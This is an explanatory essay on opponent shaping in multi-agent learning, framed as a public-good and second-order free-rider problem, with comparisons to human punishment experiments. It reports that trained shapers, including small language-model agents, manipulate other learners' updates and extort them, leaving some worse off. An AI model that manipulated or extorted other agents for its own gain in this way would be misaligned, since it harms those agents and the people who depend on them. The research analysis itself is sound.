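# Shaping effort as a public good and second-order free-riding among learning-aware agents

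## What shaping is, what it costs and who gains

Opponent shaping is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A shaping agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the other agents learn, and it does this for its own benefit. Others can benefit too. If one agent gets a habitual defector to cooperate, everyone who deals with that defector may be better off, including agents that could have done the shaping but didn't. Shaping effort then resembles a public good, and the agents that don't contribute to it resemble the second-order free-riders studied in research on punishment, who contribute their own share but leave it to others to deal with those who don't. How close the resemblance is depends on what the shaper gives up and on whether the agents being shaped gain or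 lose.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

The standard test bed is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version where both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Games with this tension between individual and common interest are called social dilemmas.

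In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 a round, while two players who always defect average −2. In both cases, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so which outcome they reach depends on how they learn.

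A naive learner is an agent that improves its own reward while treating the other agents as fixed. At each step, it works out how its expected reward would change if it cooperated slightly more or less often, then makes a small change in the better direction. The co-player's strategy usually isn't fixed, because the co-player is learning in the same way.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a compact account of where this leads. They describe a strategy by two numbers: p, the chance of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the co-player defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run rates at which players 1 and 2 cooperate, c the cost of cooperating and b the benefit it gives the other side. Player 2 cooperates at the rate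 x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, so player 1's average payoff is

b·x₂ − c·x₁ = b·q₂ + (b·r₂ − c)·x₁.

More cooperation raises player 1's payoff only if the bracket is positive, which requires the co-player's reciprocity r₂ to exceed c/b. With the payoffs above, that threshold is one half, and a co-player whose p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1 has a one in eight chance of exceeding it. Against the other seven in eight, a naive learner drifts towards defection, and as its own p falls, its co-player gains less by cooperating with it. The calculation also leaves out the main reason to reciprocate, which is that rewarding cooperation gives the other player a reason to learn to cooperate.

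Experiments mostly support this. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round across 50 training runs, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich similarly argued in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) that when agents have many possible strategies, constant defection often has the larger basin of attraction, meaning that learning leads to it from more starting points than to cooperation.

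This tendency has exceptions. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 naive learners who all played one another. When all of them learned at the same speed, the population ended in unconditional defection. When their speeds varied widely, it settled on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible payoffs, because slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for cooperation to become advantageous. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of how good each action is, can move from constant defection to cooperation when playing copies of themselves if their starting estimates are optimistic enough.

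### Two ways to steer a learner

A learning-aware agent takes into account that its co-players are learning and that its own behaviour affects what they learn. It could use this knowledge only to predict them and adapt, but a shaper also acts to change what they learn. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) defines shaping as "acting to manipulate the co-player's learning dynamics". Shaping methods fall into two main families.

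Methods in the older family differentiate through the co-player's next update. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (Foerster et al.) introduced the first of these, LOLA. While a naive learner evaluates its strategy against the co-player's current strategy, a LOLA agent evaluates it against the strategy the co-player will have after one more naive learning step. That step depends on the co-player's rewards, which depend on what the LOLA agent does, so differentiating through it adds a term to the agent's own update, called the shaping gradient. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if I return your cooperation more reliably, your next update will lean towards cooperating, which benefits me. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat in this game, with an average reward of −1.06.

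LOLA needs the co-player's strategy and learning rule, or estimates of them, and it looks only a step or so ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids both limits with M-FOS, a method that learns over many episodes against a co-player that is itself learning. Each episode is one complete run of the repeated game, after which the co-player updates its strategy as usual and the shaper chooses the strategy it will play next. After 100 episodes, the shaper adds up its scores and adjusts how it chooses. Because the total covers the whole sequence, the shaper can learn by trial and error that a sacrifice in the tenth episode raises its score in the fiftieth. SHAPER, the method of Khan and colleagues, simplifies the design to a single neural network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, so the network can track how the co-player is changing.

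In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in each family of shaping methods. Methods that differentiate through a co-player's update rely on rigid assumptions about the co-player, which are wrong if the co-player is also a shaper. Methods that learn over many episodes require dividing agents into naive learners that update often and shapers that update rarely. In their experiments, the same agent filled both roles. It adapted to its co-player within an episode, which left it open to steering, and its training across episodes taught it to steer others. So "naive" and "learning-aware" are better understood as roles an agent plays on a given timescale than as two kinds of agent.

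### Public goods and two orders of free-riding

A public good benefits every member of a group, including those who didn't help provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists street lighting as a standard example. Suppose the households on a private road fund its lamps through voluntary contributions. The lamps light the road for everyone, and one person's use of the light leaves no less for others. A household that uses the light but pays nothing is a first-order free-rider.

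Now suppose one resident spends her evenings knocking on non-payers' doors until they give in. Her neighbours who have always paid but never knocked on a door get a better-lit road too. They are second-order free-riders because they benefit from the cooperation her efforts produce without sharing in those efforts.

Research on second-order free-riding has mostly dealt with punishment. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* points out that if punishing is costly, people who contribute without punishing do better than people who do both. In theory, according to *When Punishment Pays*, non-punishers should then spread and displace punishers, which makes punishment unstable and reduces cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes penalties more favorably, as a way of exchanging one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one, since the group gets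 its good but spends extra resources on monitoring and deterrence. Shaping fits the same scheme if the shaper takes on the work of getting others to contribute and the other agents do gain from that work.

### What a shaper gives up

Shaping effort is whatever a shaper gives up to steer others, and its most basic form is reward forgone in play. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a shaper that cooperates to teach cooperation earns 1 less in that round than it would by defecting. Lu and colleagues observed a shaper giving up reward early for later gain when M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become sufficiently cooperative, and only then began to exploit it. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found the same pattern with a different algorithm, with little defection early on and exploitation towards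 the end. How much a shaper gives up also depends on its opponent. When Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained small language models as shapers, the shapers had to cooperate for longer before they could exploit opponents that started out mostly defecting.

A shaper can also transfer part of its own reward to a co-player that behaves as intended. These transfers are easier to measure than forgone reward, but they change the game itself because they alter the co-player's payoffs.

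Shaping also requires training and computation. A LOLA agent has to calculate second derivatives at every update, and these are noisy when it must estimate them from experience. M-FOS needs 100 of its opponent's learning steps to complete a single sequence, and Lu and colleagues ran thousands of games in parallel. Forgone reward and payments recur with every new learner, but a shaper of the M-FOS or SHAPER type can be ready for use once its training is over. Khan and colleagues, for example, froze their shapers after training and then tested them on new naive learners. An agent that has already been trained to shape, and then waits for another agent to do it, therefore avoids only the forgone reward and payments.

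### Who gains from one agent's shaping

Whether this is a free-rider problem depends on whether everyone gains from one agent's shaping, and whether another agent that is able to shape can get that gain without making the effort itself.

A shaper maximises its own reward, and nothing in that objective protects the learner it steers. The table compares average scores when two naive learners play each other with average scores when a shaper replaces one of them. Each game has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row. All scores reflect any reward given up during play, but they don't account for the computation used.

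| Experiment | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaped learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues: LOLA, prisoner's dilemma | −1.99 each | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Lu and colleagues: M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 each | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Khan and colleagues: SHAPER, Coin Game | 0.47 and 0.26 | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| Khan and colleagues: SHAPER, "IPD in the Matrix" | 5.56 each | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues: language models, prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
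| Garcia Segura and colleagues: language models, stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The shaper gains in all six rows, but the learner gains in only three. LOLA leaves both sides better off, though the shaper gains more. M-FOS, a much stronger shaper in the same game, leaves the learner worse off than mutual defection would. Their combined score still rises from −3.96 to −2.65, so a rise in the group's total does not prove that everyone gained.

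The usual name for the shaper's strategy is extortion, which means inducing others to cooperate while keeping more than an equal share of the gain. Weis and colleagues call it the optimal strategy against a naive learner. Extortion in the strict sense still leaves the victim a reason to cooperate, since cooperating earns it more than refusing would. M-FOS exploited its opponent more harshly. Because a naive learner adjusts in small steps, M-FOS could switch between extortion and plain defection and gain from this before the learner adapted. When Lu and colleagues replaced the learner with one that immediately found its best reply, M-FOS instead used a strategy close to textbook extortion.

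The results of shaping depend as much on the game as on the method. In a stag hunt, where the high payoff comes only if both players try for it, the shaper has no reason to keep the learner's score down, and both reached nearly the maximum of 4. "IPD in the Matrix" is a prisoner's dilemma on a grid in which players gather "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they meet, and the coins they hold determine how they play. SHAPER collected most of the defect coins early, so the learner got used to playing with the cooperate coins, and both scores roughly quadrupled. The shaper does not always earn more than the learner, since an M-FOS agent in the same game earned 15.49 while its learner earned 23.88. In the Coin Game, players score by collecting coins and hurt each other by taking the other's colour. That result deserves less weight because Khan and colleagues found that a practised shaper could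 simply take every coin before a beginner reached it, which deprives the learner of coins more than it teaches it.

The second question is harder to answer with two players. A naive learner scored −1.54 against a LOLA agent and would have scored −1.04 by using LOLA itself, so in that experiment it did worse by leaving the shaping to the other agent. But the naive learner was also the one being shaped. A second-order free-rider is a bystander that could do the shaping but is content to let another agent do it, and a two-player game cannot include a bystander.

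Shaping can still have a free-rider problem even though a lone shaper usually gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such problems can arise even where contributing would be worthwhile if few others did. The resident on the private road may find it worthwhile to knock on doors when nobody else will, but still much prefer that a neighbour did it.

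## A worked model of the choice to shape or wait

Shaping can benefit a whole group, and LOLA's update rule shows how much of that benefit a self-interested shaper takes into account. A small game with two potential shapers shows when one of them does better by waiting for the other to shape.

### The shaper's share of the gain

With two agents, LOLA's shaping gradient is a product of two factors, as can be read off the formula in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024). One factor is the effect of the shaper's parameters, the numbers that determine its strategy, on the co-player's next update. The other is the effect of the co-player's parameters on the shaper's value, meaning the total reward it can expect. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, derived the version for any number of players, in which the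 shaper adds up this product over all its co-players. If each agent's strategy is a single number θ and its value is V, agent i's shaping gradient is proportional to

Σⱼ (∂²Vⱼ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ) · (∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ),

where j runs over the co-players. A naive learner j moves in whatever direction raises Vⱼ, so the first bracket measures how much i can change j's direction. The second measures what a change in j is worth to i. What it is worth to everyone else does not appear.

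A shaper acting for the whole group would replace Vᵢ in the second bracket with W, the sum of all members' values. If the n members share a gain equally, ∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ is one n-th of ∂W/∂θⱼ, and the private shaping gradient is one n-th of the group's. The same gap appears if shaping is a single decision that takes effort c and brings the group a total gain of G. The group has a net gain if G exceeds c, but a lone shaper does only if G/n exceeds c. In a group of five, a self-interested agent would therefore turn down shaping that takes effort 1 and brings the group a total gain of 4.

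Using W throughout would also change the rest of LOLA's update, which covers the direct effect of the agent's own behaviour. An agent that counts only its own reward in that part cooperates too little, which is first-order free-riding. If it counts only its own reward in the shaping gradient, it shapes too little, which is the root of second-order free-riding. When Letcher and colleagues removed the shaping gradient and left agents able only to anticipate each other's next step, the agents mostly defected in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

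Other shaping methods have the same gap. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for Advantage Alignment, which uses "advantages", or how much better an action is than the agent's usual play. The shaper favours actions that are good for a co-player if earlier play went well for the shaper, and avoids them if it went badly. The formula does not include how earlier play went for third parties.

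Equal sharing is a simplification. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that starts to cooperate loses 1 and gives each co-player 2. With five players, the total rises by 7 and the shaper gets 2, which is 29% of the gain rather than the 20% it would get under equal sharing. With two players, the shaper still gets 2, but the total rises by only 1 because the learner loses 1. A lone shaper then has more reason to shape than the pair as a whole has, so too little shaping is a problem only in groups of three or more.

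One remedy is to change the shaper's payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues did this with a language-model shaper, so that it did best under mutual cooperation, while its opponent kept the ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs. They report that the shaper could steer play to an outcome that was good for both. Their game had no bystanders, so it did not test whether such a shaper would act when another agent could do the shaping instead.

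### Three versions of one game

The following example takes its payoffs from *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), which extended shaping to games with three to five players. The example's assumptions about how learners respond are invented for illustration.

Five players meet repeatedly. Two of them, A and B, can shape, and the other three are naive learners that defect unless someone shapes them. In each round, a player earns 2 for every co-player that cooperates, plus 1 if it defects. With two players, the game would be the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section with 3 added to every payoff.

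Shaping here means cooperating on condition that the learners do so too, and waiting means defecting. A shaper does not stop cooperating when the other potential shaper defects, so it gives up the bonus for defecting, which is 1 per round. The table gives the payoffs of A and B once the learners' behavior has stabilized.

| Assumption about the learners | Both shape | Only one shapes | Neither shapes |
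|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One shaper converts all three | 8 and 8 | Shaper 6, waiter 9 | 1 and 1 |
| (b) It takes two shapers to convert them | 8 and 8 | Shaper 0, waiter 3 | 1 and 1 |
| (c) Each shaper adds 0.3 cooperators on average | 3.2 and 3.2 | Shaper 0.6, waiter 3.6 | 1 and 1 |

In case (a), if both shape, all five players cooperate and each earns 2 × 4 = 8. If only A shapes, A has three cooperating co-players and earns 2 × 3 = 6. B has four and defects itself, so it earns 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. If neither shapes, everyone defects and earns 1. B's best reply is to wait if A shapes (9 against 8) and to shape if A waits (6 against 1). This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

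In case (b), a lone shaper converts nobody. It cooperates among four defectors and earns 0, while the waiter earns 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Shaping now earns more than waiting if the other agent shapes (8 against 3) but less if the other agent waits (0 against 1), so each does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. If B shapes with probability s, A expects 8s from shaping and 3s + (1 − s) from waiting, so s only has to exceed one sixth for shaping to be better.

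In case (c), if both A and B shape, each has one cooperating shaper and an average of 0.6 cooperating learners beside it, so each earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. If only one shapes, it earns 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the waiter earns 2 × 1.3 + 1 = 3.6. If both wait, each earns 1. Each agent earns 0.4 more by waiting, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both shaped than if both waited, so A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own.

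In all three cases, a potential shaper gains 2 for each extra learner its own effort converts and loses 1 by cooperating, so shaping leaves it better off if its effort converts more than half a learner on average. In case (a), the first shaper converts three learners and the second converts none. In case (b), the first converts none and the second converts three. Whether there is a free-rider problem among shapers therefore depends more on how much one more shaper adds than on how much shaping achieves in total.

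Case (a) also contains a possibility that Mancur Olson considered in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): a member may gain enough from a public good to provide all of it alone. A lone shaper raises its own payoff from 1 to 6, which makes shaping worthwhile even though it receives only 5 of the total gain of 28. A would therefore shape if B could not, so the difficulty arises only because both can shape.

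The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count chicken as a free-rider problem, because it reserves the term for cases in which the incentive not to contribute endangers the efficient production of a good. Excluding chicken is reasonable for the two drivers. In case (a), though, the learners' cooperation is a good that nobody produces if A and B both wait.

The waiter here free-rides at both levels because it also defects, whereas the second-order free-riders in research on punishment cooperate. If B cooperated unconditionally while A did the shaping, B would earn 8, the same as it earns as a second shaper. Making cooperation conditional doesn't lower B's payoff once everyone cooperates, so B gains from waiting only because it defects. Shaping would add a separate second-order burden only if it required something beyond cooperating, such as payments, training or a period of losses.

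### When many agents could shape and one is enough

Case (a) extends to any number of potential shapers. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed the general form, in which one volunteer can provide a good for everyone, and connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had observed among bystanders in emergencies.

Let n be the number of potential shapers, b the benefit each gets if at least one acts, and c the amount an agent loses by acting. An agent that acts gets b − c for certain. An agent that waits gets b if another agent acts and nothing otherwise. There are n equilibria in which one agent acts and the rest wait. Identical agents that cannot communicate have no way of choosing among these equilibria, and if they all behave alike, each must randomise.

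Let q be the probability that an agent abstains. The other n − 1 agents all abstain with probability q^(n−1). An agent randomises only if acting and waiting are equally good, so

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table gives this probability for a cost of half the benefit and for case (a), where converting the three learners is worth 6 to each potential shaper and the cost is 1.

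| Potential shapers | Each abstains, c/b = 1/2 | Nobody acts, c/b = 1/2 | Nobody acts, c/b = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 71% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 11% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 14% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 50% | Nearly 17% |

Adding potential shapers makes it less likely that any of them shapes. The probability that nobody shapes never exceeds c/b, however, so when c is small relative to b, the free-rider problem remains small even in a large group. Each agent's expected payoff is b − c whatever the group's size, the same as if it had shaped with certainty. Agents therefore gain nothing on average from the chance to leave shaping to others, because the risk that nobody shapes cancels the benefit of sometimes avoiding c.

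People only partly follow this model. In a laboratory experiment, Goeree, Holt and Smith (*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that outcomes without any volunteer became rarer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this as the typical pattern in such experiments. Goeree and colleagues could explain it by adding random noise to the choices in the model, because with enough players, even a small chance of volunteering by mistake makes it likely that somebody will.

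Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, offer a different explanation, that some people prefer to be the one who helps. They gave every member of a group except one a $10 bonus, and let those with the bonus volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help the member without one. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants had this preference, depending on the cost and on whether donors received public recognition. A shaper that maximises only its own reward does not, so this explanation does not apply to it. An explanation based on noise might, since learning agents often try actions at random.

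The outlook is worse if one shaper is not enough. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies groups in which the good requires a minimum number of contributors, more than one but fewer than the whole group. Contributors do not get their cost back if the effort fails. Nobody contributing is then always an equilibrium, because a single contribution achieves nothing. Even in the best equilibrium in which all members behave alike, the chance of success falls as the group grows. With four members and a threshold of two, the only such equilibrium is for nobody to contribute if the cost is more than about 44% of the benefit. At a cost of half the benefit, four potential shapers would therefore achieve nothing if two were needed, but would succeed about 60% of the time if one were enough. Alliances face a similar threshold problem, but they can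 make each member's behaviour depend on the others'.

### Who gives in first

The volunteer's dilemma allows only one decision, but a potential shaper can wait and then act if nobody else has. This turns the problem into a war of attrition, a contest in which each side loses payoff until one gives in. In *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) traces the first such models to evolutionary biology, where they described conflict between animals.

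In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) applied the idea to public goods. In their model, everyone values the good equally, but each person's cost of providing it is known only to that person. In one equilibrium, people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost provides the good, but only after a delay during which everyone goes without it.

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, studied volunteering when everyone knows everyone else's costs. If the game has no end, the model doesn't determine who volunteers, because for every member there is an equilibrium in which that member volunteers at once. A known end date changes this, because each person eventually reaches a point when too little time remains to recover the cost of volunteering.

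Suppose that A and B are in case (a) for 100 rounds and must first train themselves to shape, which reduces A's total payoff by 50 and B's by 100. A lone shaper then gains 5 a round, so A can make up its loss if it starts by round 90, and B if it starts by round 80. After round 80, A knows that B will never start, so A starts at once. Shortly before round 80, B would rather wait the few rounds until A has to start, and A knows this, so A gains nothing by waiting. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so A shapes from the first round and B never does.

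Other things being equal, the volunteer is generally the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one who will enjoy the good for longest. Among shapers, this suggests the volunteer will be an agent that has already completed its training or expects to deal with the learners for a long time. Agents delay because their costs are hidden from each other, so agents that could inspect each other's costs might avoid the delay.

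Unequal costs do not always settle who acts. If agents in the one-shot volunteer's dilemma randomise, the one with the lowest cost acts *least* often. An agent with a high cost will randomise only if the others are fairly likely to leave the job undone, which requires the low-cost agent to abstain often. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, consider this prediction a poor model of human behaviour, and groups in their punishment experiment mostly left the job to the member with the lowest cost. He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that the randomised equilibrium is unstable when successful strategies spread over time. Depending on where it starts, the population can settle on a state in which the low-cost member always acts or, under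 some conditions, one in which that member never acts and the others randomise. If potential shapers learn in a similar way whether to shape, the one with the lowest cost could end up as the free-rider.

### What the model leaves out

In the example, A and B steer only the learners. Real shapers may also try to steer each other, in which case more shaping can do harm. Letcher and colleagues built a game in which two agents pedal a tandem while facing opposite ways. They need to coordinate, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Two LOLA agents both push forwards, each expecting the other to adapt, and both end up worse off, with an average loss of 4/9. The average loss was zero for a modified method that reduces shaping when it conflicts with stability.

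The model also assumes that a shaper cooperates as much as the learners do. A shaper may instead extort the learners and keep more for itself, as Souly and colleagues' shapers often did in this game. Suppose that in case (a) the lone shaper defects in half of the rounds and the three learners still cooperate. The shaper's payoff rises from 6 to 6.5, while the waiter's falls from 9 to 8 and each learner's from 6 to 5. Waiting becomes less attractive because the learners now bear part of the cost of shaping. Extortion can therefore reduce free-riding among shapers, but it also makes the public good worth less to everyone else.

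If a shaper could direct the learners' cooperation towards itself alone, as it might when players interact in pairs, the waiter would get no benefit from them. Potential shapers would then have a reason to race each other. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that their analysis no longer applies once someone would rather do a job than let a particular rival do it, and suggest that people might then volunteer simply to keep the rival out.

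The payoffs in the example describe play after the learners have converted, which may take a long time. In Foerster and colleagues' formula, the shaping gradient is proportional to the size of the learner's steps, so a learner that moves half as far at each update gives the shaper half as much influence. Until the learners in case (a) convert, a lone shaper earns 0 a round, 1 less than if nobody shaped. Afterwards it earns 5 more than if nobody shaped. Over 100 rounds, a lone shaper comes out ahead only if the learners convert within 83 rounds, whereas the waiter gains from the first round because it has a cooperator to exploit. If conversion takes 90 rounds, the average payoffs are 2.6 each if both shape, 0.6 for a lone shaper, 3.6 for the waiter and 1 each if neither shapes. A and B then face a prisoner's dilemma again, even though one shaper would eventually have converted everyone.

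## Costly punishment in human groups

Shaping in the worked example lowered an agent's payoff no more than cooperating did, but punishing lowers the punisher's payoff further, even for people who already contribute. Researchers usually study costly punishment with a public goods game. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among them. In a group of five with a multiplier of 3, a member who puts in 1 gets back only 0.6, so contributing costs 0.4 even though it raises the group's total earnings by 2.

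### Why punishers lose ground

Toshio Yamagishi's *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986) is a standard reference for the second-order problem. It distinguishes "elementary" cooperation, contributing to the good itself, from "instrumental" cooperation, contributing to a system that sanctions people who don't. A sanctioning system is itself a public good, so people can free-ride on it too. Yamagishi later replicated the main findings with 48 groups of four Americans. Without a sanctioning system, the Americans cooperated more than the Japanese participants had, but he did not find the difference he had predicted in how much the two nationalities would give to a sanctioning system.

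Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, express the punisher's handicap in one line:

punisher's payoff = plain cooperator's payoff − ε·y,

where ε is the cost of punishing one defector and y is the share of defectors in the population. The handicap shrinks as defectors become rare, but it never turns into an advantage.

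In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) describe what happens when people copy the most successful strategies. While nobody defects, punishers have nobody to punish and do as well as other contributors. When a few defectors occasionally appear, only the punishers bear the cost of driving them out, so the punishers' share of the population shrinks slightly each time. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter anyone, and the next defectors take over. Punishers then have trouble coming back. With the numbers above and a cost of 0.03 for each defector punished, a lone punisher among four defectors loses 0.4 by contributing and another 0.12 by punishing, while defectors elsewhere neither gain nor lose anything.

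This argument assumes that punishment benefits the group, which is often untrue. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran games with 7,100 participants under 360 conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes fully, because punishing costs both sides money. In a second wave with more groups per condition, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could communicate. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer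 (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, also note that efficiency often fails to improve when players can retaliate against their punishers. A member who declines to punish is not free-riding if punishment lowers the group's earnings.

### When one punisher is enough

As mentioned above, Diekmann and Przepiorka found that groups left punishment to the member with the lowest cost. Their experiment turned punishing into a volunteer's dilemma. In it, 216 students in Zurich played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. In each round, one randomly chosen member could steal 50 units from each of the other three. The victims then decided independently whether to reclaim the money. If at least one did, all three got their money back, but each victim who reclaimed it paid a cost. From round 16, the thief also lost 60 units if anyone reclaimed the money.

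| Cost of reclaiming for the three victims | Thefts reversed by at least one victim | Thefts reversed by exactly one victim | Theft rate with the penalty in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 35, 25, 35 | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55, 55, 55 | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 65, 55, 65 | 60% | 53% | 41% |

With equal costs of 25, the volunteer's dilemma model predicts that nobody will act in 35% of cases, and the observed figure was 27%. More surprisingly, when costs were unequal (second row rather than first), victims reversed more thefts and thieves stole about half as often, even though two victims' costs were higher and nobody's was lower. The fourth row compares with the third in the same way. Raising two victims' costs helped everyone see who should act.

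In the last two rows, reclaiming costs more than the 50 units it recovers, so a purely self-interested victim would never do it. Diekmann and Przepiorka attribute the punishment that occurred anyway to a preference for punishing. They doubt that spite was the main motive, since victims reclaimed at similar rates whether or not doing so hurt the thief. The punishment in these two rows is therefore no reason to expect a self-interested shaper to act at a loss.

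Other kinds of punishment need several people to be effective. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) considers mild punishments such as open disapproval, which are unlikely to stop misbehaviour if only one or two people use them. Its experiment used groups of 10 and made punishments too weak for any single participant to deter a free-rider. This situation resembles case (b) of the worked example, in which a lone shaper achieves nothing.

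### Making everyone pay

One proposed solution to second-order free-riding is to punish people who don't punish free-riders. This also lowers the punisher's payoff, so members who punish only first-order free-riders do better than members who also punish second-order free-riders, and the same problem recurs at every further level. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes this as an infinite regress.

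A common fund can end the regress. Members pay into it in advance, as taxpayers pay for a police force, and the money goes towards fining both those who don't contribute to the public good and those who don't pay into the fund. No further level of punishment is needed, because everyone who pays into the fund is already helping to punish those who don't.

Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) illustrate the effect with four people who each have one token and can keep it or pay it into a fund. The fund spends everything it receives on fining those who kept theirs. Keeping the token is better if at most one of the others pays, and paying is better if all three do. If each token paid in buys fines worth three tokens, paying is better even when only two of the others pay. The fund turns second-order free-riding into a stag hunt, in which everyone paying and nobody paying are both stable.

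Their experiment compared four rules for using such a fund. In each of 15 rounds, students in 43 groups of four divided 20 tokens between themselves and a public good, with contributions multiplied by 1.6, and could pay up to 9 more tokens into the fund. A computer then took tokens from the worst offender, the next worst, and so on until the fund ran out. Depending on the group, it punished only people who gave too little to the public good, only people who paid too little into the fund, or both, in one order or the other. Participants paid more into the fund when the computer punished only those who underpaid it, or punished them first. Contributions to the public good were high only when the computer punished people who underpaid the fund first and people who gave too little to the public good second. With the opposite order, the fund ran short because few people feared being fined for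 underpaying it.

In a second experiment with 29 groups, each token in the fund bought three tokens' worth of fines. The order of punishment then made no difference, because enough money remained for both purposes. Groups that punished non-payers first did not earn significantly more than the others in either experiment. In the first, they cooperated more but spent the gains on enforcement, partly because they kept paying into the fund even after everyone contributed.

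In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, Salahshour (2021) reached a similar conclusion from simulations of 10,000 individuals playing in groups of nine. Funds became established only if they spent some of their money on fining non-payers and some on fining people who undermined the fund's main purpose. They became established more easily if they returned unspent money to those who had paid. Salahshour also let defectors set up funds for punishing cooperators, and these funds prevailed when fines were powerful but the public good yielded little. Solving the second-order problem therefore sustains punishment but doesn't guarantee that it promotes cooperation.

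In these studies, a fixed rule determines who gets punished. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, left the decision to a leader who could keep any money not spent on punishment. Forty-five groups of six students, each with one leader and five followers, played 15 rounds. A follower could keep 100 tokens or put them all into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided among the followers, so contributing cost the follower 60. In 27 groups, each follower then chose whether to give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could spend 20 tokens to take 40 from a follower. In the other 18 groups, the experimenters gave the leader 120 tokens, as much as a leader with every follower's support would have.

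Average contributions exceeded 80% in 8 of the 27 groups that funded their own leader and in none of the 18 groups whose leader was funded externally. Leaders who depended on their followers for funding punished non-contributors more heavily than externally funded leaders, who had nothing to gain from punishing. Overall average contributions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group, because groups that funded their own leader tended to become either very cooperative or very uncooperative.

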